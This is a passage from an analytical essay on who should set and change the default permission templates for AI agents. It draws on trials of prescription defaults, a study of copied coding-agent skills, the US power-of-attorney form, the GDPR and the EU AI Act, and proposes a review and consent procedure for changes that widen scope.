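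Unlike a law, a default doesn't bind people who disagree with it, and users can still edit or refuse a template. The template's author could therefore be seen as only making a suggestion, as long as users notice the setting, understand it and can change it. The best place to test this is among experts who see the setting every time they use it and can change it in a second.

### What default quantities did to doctors' prescriptions

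Many doctors write prescriptions in an electronic form that already has a number of tablets filled in. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, tested a lower number for opioid painkillers at a large health system in the Bronx. They randomly assigned 36 clinics and emergency departments to either the usual form, which typically started at 30 tablets or blank, or a new one that started at 10. Prescribers could enter any number in either form. The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients who had not had an opioid prescription in the previous six months.

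| Form | 10 tablets or fewer, before | 10 tablets or fewer, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New form, starting at 10 | 38.3% | 54.1% | +15.8 points |
| Usual form | 28.4% | 36.0% | +7.6 points |

After adjustment for differences between the sites, prescribers and patients, the new default raised the share of small prescriptions by 7.6 points (95% interval 6.1 to 9.2), coincidentally the same as the rise under the usual form. This effect amounts to about 470 more small prescriptions among the 6,163 prescriptions at the sites with the new form. The average prescription shrank by 2.1 tablets. The effect didn't wear off, since the share of small prescriptions rose another 2.0 points after the first six months.

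Doctors at the sites with the new form still wrote about 46% of prescriptions for more than 10 tablets, so the reply is right that a default leaves people in control. But one change to the form altered several hundred patients' prescriptions. Users probably correct a template less often than these doctors corrected the form, because the doctors had a single visible number to check and the inbox template has twelve permissions.

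A default can also be too low for some people. Patients overall didn't need repeat prescriptions significantly more often, but in an exploratory analysis, the new form increased repeat prescriptions by 4.8 points more for the most tightly controlled opioids in the trial than for the others.

*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* describes the opposite change, in which an emergency department's form stopped suggesting 20 tablets of oxycodone with acetaminophen and prescribers had to enter a number themselves. The average prescription shrank by 15%, which added up to about 3,200 fewer tablets over four months. Surgical residents showed no significant change, possibly because the old default had already shaped their habits. This was a before-and-after study, so part of the 15% may reflect a general decline in opioid prescribing. In the Bronx, a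 before-and-after comparison at the sites with the new form would have given an effect of 15.8 points, about twice the adjusted effect.

Lemken's review also mentions a few studies in which a default kept influencing people after the original conditions were restored. If people come to prefer the defaults they are given, a template's popularity is poor evidence that its users would have chosen its permissions themselves.

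### Central approval and copied skills

Employees need an administrator's approval to create an agent from one of Microsoft's workplace templates. According to Microsoft, an employee can look up a template's description, skills, developer and required policies before requesting an agent. The administrator then approves the request, activates the template and assigns licences and policies. The employee can create the agent only after these steps, and it then appears under its creator in the organisation chart.

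Employees can't edit permissions in the set-up form. If they find the agent's scope too wide, they can decline to create it, or pause or delete it afterwards. This arrangement relies heavily on the administrator's review of the template. Administrators have an advantage over users because they see a request before the agent has any access and can compare it with others. But they too can approve requests without scrutiny, especially if dozens arrive every week.

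Skills for coding agents mostly spread without any such approval. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) collected 18,463 skills from a public registry and 23,199 from software projects on GitHub. By matching names and text, they identified 2,462 software engineering skills that developers had copied. Three quarters of these (1,841) were nearly identical to the original when developers added them to a project, and developers never changed 53% of the copies afterwards.

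Gao and colleagues read the edits in 188 copies that developers had altered when they first copied them. Developers often rewrote the description of when to use the skill (38.8% of these copies) and the guidance on tools and scripts (30.3%). They rarely changed the instructions for recovering from failures (5.9%), dealing with the user (1.6%) or monitoring the work (0.5%).

A skill's instructions for dealing with the user often tell the agent to get consent before a consequential step, such as deleting a branch of a project's code. People who copy a skill with such a rule usually keep the original author's decision about when the agent will stop and ask. If the author forgot to include a rule, hardly anyone adds one.

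Developers changed other constraints more often, adjusting bans or recommendations in 31% of the altered copies. They altered only a quarter of all skills when they copied them, so this is roughly 8% of copied skills. Some of the other developers presumably read the constraints and agreed with them. The matching method also misses skills that people renamed or heavily rewrote, so the true share of near-exact copies is probably somewhat lower than three quarters.

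Only about 15% of the registry's skills and 12% of those in projects used the optional field for allowed tools, so anyone reviewing a skill has to read its prose. The author can also be hard to identify, because developers who adapted a skill often removed its licence and authorship claims.

Copying also cuts a template off from later corrections. Of the copies that developers never edited, 40% had an original that had since changed. If a change removed a dangerous instruction, the copies still have it. A template that updates automatically would receive the correction, but it would also receive a malicious update from anyone who took over the author's account. Gao and colleagues cite research on npm, a registry of shared code where over 100,000 packages can depend on a single one, so an attacker who steals one account can infect much of the registry.

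### What template authors stand to gain

Vendors earn more when people use their agents more, and an agent that keeps stopping to ask gets less done. A missing permission leads to failed tasks and complaints within days, while an excess one doesn't hurt the vendor until something goes wrong. Users also want fewer interruptions, so their interests often match the vendor's. They conflict over permissions that are occasionally useful and very rarely disastrous. If a forwarding rule leaks the mail of one customer in 50,000, the leak will barely affect the vendor's usage figures, but that customer may lose a great deal.

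Administrators have more reason to narrow an agent's scope, since they have to answer for a leak and get little credit for work that a less restricted agent might have done. But their interests can still differ from their staff's. An administrator may favour frequent permission prompts even if nobody reads them, because an employee who clicked "Allow" will share the blame.

Plugin developers want their tool to work for every customer. Asking for broad access saves them from working out which permission a failed request needed, and leaves room for features they haven't written yet. Large vendors can also request more access than they need, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's Gmail connector. Excess permissions could come from carelessness or self-interest, so counting them can't show why anyone requested them.

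Colleagues who share their own templates may do harm without meaning to. They set the template up for one account and one way of working, and they have no particular reason to maintain it once they move on. Some shared agents, such as Notion's, also have access that their users lack, so a shared template can expose its author's files.

Given these incentives, a vendor's product team is a poor judge of its own request for wider access, and a plugin developer's colleague isn't much better at judging the developer's. The reviewer should be someone who would have to deal with any damage the wider access caused, such as the vendor's security staff or the customer's administrator. An administrator who wants to remove permissions should consult the people who use the template, because they know which jobs would stop working.

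### A form that separates ordinary powers from dangerous ones

American law faces the same problem with paper forms. In a power of attorney, one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to act for them. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that US states can adopt, includes a ready-made form that resembles a task template in many ways.

The form lists thirteen subjects, such as real property, banks, taxes and lawsuits. The principal can initial subjects one by one or initial "All Preceding Subjects" once. The Act defines each label in detail. For instance, initialling the line for banks lets the agent open and close accounts, withdraw money and borrow against the principal's possessions. A label such as "write access" is rarely defined as precisely.

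A second list contains up to eight acts that even "All Preceding Subjects" doesn't cover. They include making gifts, changing who receives a pension or insurance payout, revoking a trust and passing the agent's authority to someone else. The agent may perform one of these acts only if the principal has initialled the line for it, beneath a warning that such acts could significantly reduce the principal's property or change who gets it. According to the Act's official commentary, the drafters wanted separate initials to make people less likely to grant these powers by accident.

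The inbox template could copy this structure. One "Allow all" button would let the agent read, label, archive and draft emails. Sending without a prompt, if the vendor ever offered it, would need a separate tick. So would letting the agent pass its access to a helper agent, which corresponds to a line on the legal form.

The ordinary list is still broad. The line for real property allows the agent to sell the principal's home, and so does the single mark that covers all subjects. A sale at a fair price leaves the principal with the money, which may be why only gifts need separate initials. The drafters could also rely on legal protections that don't carry over to software. A human agent has a legal duty to act in good faith, stay within the authority granted and keep records, and may have to pay damages for failing to do so. Nobody can sue a language model, so a template for AI agents needs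 a much shorter ordinary list.

Two of the Act's other rules would be dangerous defaults for an AI agent. Under the Act, an agent's authority doesn't lapse with time unless the document provides otherwise, and if two grants overlap, the broader one applies. Claude Code's rule that a ban overrides a grant is safer. The drafters explain in the commentary that separate initials are meant to make people think, but they give no evidence that this works. Someone who approves permission prompts out of habit might initial eight lines the same way.

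Another advantage of the form is that its drafters gain nothing when a principal initials an extra line. Once a state has adopted the list, changing it generally takes a new law. No vendor could change its templates that slowly, but it can at least require someone who doesn't profit from wider access to approve it too.

### What European law requires

Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to process by default only the personal data that each specific purpose needs. The rule covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it. A vendor would have trouble justifying an inbox template that reads contacts and the calendar by default, since sorting mail requires neither.

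The duty falls on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. A plugin developer who publishes a template but never handles anyone's mail may not be a controller, even if they chose every setting. In that case, the vendor or employer that adopts the template has to check it.

In its 2019 *Planet49* ruling, the EU's highest court held that a preselected box doesn't give valid consent, because consent requires an active step. The case concerned a German company running an online lottery, which had used a ticked box to get consent for cookies, so visitors who objected had to untick it. Under this ruling, a vendor that relies on consent to read people's contacts can't get it from a preselected permission. But the ruling doesn't outlaw every preselected box in a template. Companies can often process data on grounds other than consent, such as the need to fulfil a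 contract, and permission to delete a message mainly concerns what the agent may do rather than what data it may use.

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the supplier to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the article calls automation bias.

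Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since developers who knew about incidents were no more careful in the survey described earlier. The requirement that people can override and stop the system gives a template author something more definite to build.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates that EU lawmakers agreed in July 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An inbox assistant will usually fall outside both groups. But an administrator who turns a general agent into one that ranks job applicants may take on the supplier's duties under another part of the Act.

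### A procedure for changing templates

People can reasonably write whatever template they like for their own agent. Once they share it, other people's authority depends on it, and each change should go through five steps:

1. A named person takes responsibility for the template.
2. The system records every version, including who changed what and why.
3. Someone other than the author reviews the change before it reaches anyone.
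4. If the change widens the agent's scope, each existing user has to agree before it applies to them.
5. If the change narrows the scope, it applies at once, and users get a notice.

The name of a template's author needs to be in a record that users can't edit, since people who copy skills often delete it from the text. Naming the author gives users someone to complain to and a reviewer someone to question, but it won't stop people from following the defaults. Lemken found that defaults work about as well when their designers disclose them.

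For each change, the version history should list both the new wording and the resulting permissions. It should also record which version each agent is running, so that the vendor can find everyone affected by a bad version. Gao and colleagues recommend that users who copy a template set up alerts for changes to the original.

To decide whether a change widens the scope, let *A* be the set of actions the agent may take without asking the person, and *P* the set it may take after asking. Actions that an automated reviewer decides belong in *A*. A change needs no fresh consent if:

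*A*(new) ⊆ *A*(old), and *A*(new) ∪ *P*(new) ⊆ *A*(old) ∪ *P*(old)

In words, the agent can't do anything new unasked, and nothing that was off limits becomes allowed. Each action has to include its data, accounts, amounts and dates, because a longer period or a higher spending limit also gives the agent more authority.

| Change to "Tidy my inbox" | Fresh consent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reading mail older than a month | No | The agent can see less |
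| Ask the person before archiving, instead of using an automated reviewer | No | The person gains a decision |
| Send messages without asking | Yes | The person loses a decision |
| Remove saving attachments and add forwarding rules | Yes | The number of permissions is the same, but forwarding is new |
| Keep access for a year instead of a week | Yes | The agent can act on 51 more weeks of mail |
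| Archive all mail older than a week, instead of only answered threads | Yes | The agent may now file unanswered letters |

The last change is easy to miss if the old limit to answered threads existed only in the instructions, because the permission list will look the same before and after. The reviewer therefore has to compare the instructions too, and treat a new instruction as widening the agent's authority if the agent will do something its owner hasn't agreed to.

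Consent is the weakest of the five steps, because people who miss dangerous permission prompts will also miss dangerous updates. Review therefore has to come first, and it also takes less time. If 10,000 users each spend 20 seconds on a request, they spend about 56 hours in total, whereas one reviewer might need an hour. Vendors can send fewer requests by combining several changes into one request, as long as people can accept some changes and refuse others.

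If records show that nearly everyone approves an action, a template's author could reasonably offer users a setting that lets the agent act without asking, but should not turn it on for them. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since people may have grown tired of the question.

Narrowing a template's permissions needs no consent because waiting for it would leave people exposed to a danger the author already knows about. In an emergency, such as an attack that uses forwarding rules, the author should be able to remove a permission immediately and have the change reviewed afterwards. Narrowing can still cause harm. For example, an agent that loses access to older mail might stop finding the invoices someone needs for their taxes, so the notice should describe which jobs will stop working and how to ask for the permission back.

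People who don't answer a request for wider scope should keep the version they have. The vendor then has to support two versions, which costs money and may become impractical after a few years. The vendor can retire the old version after a notice period. People who never answered would then lose the template, but their agents wouldn't gain any authority.
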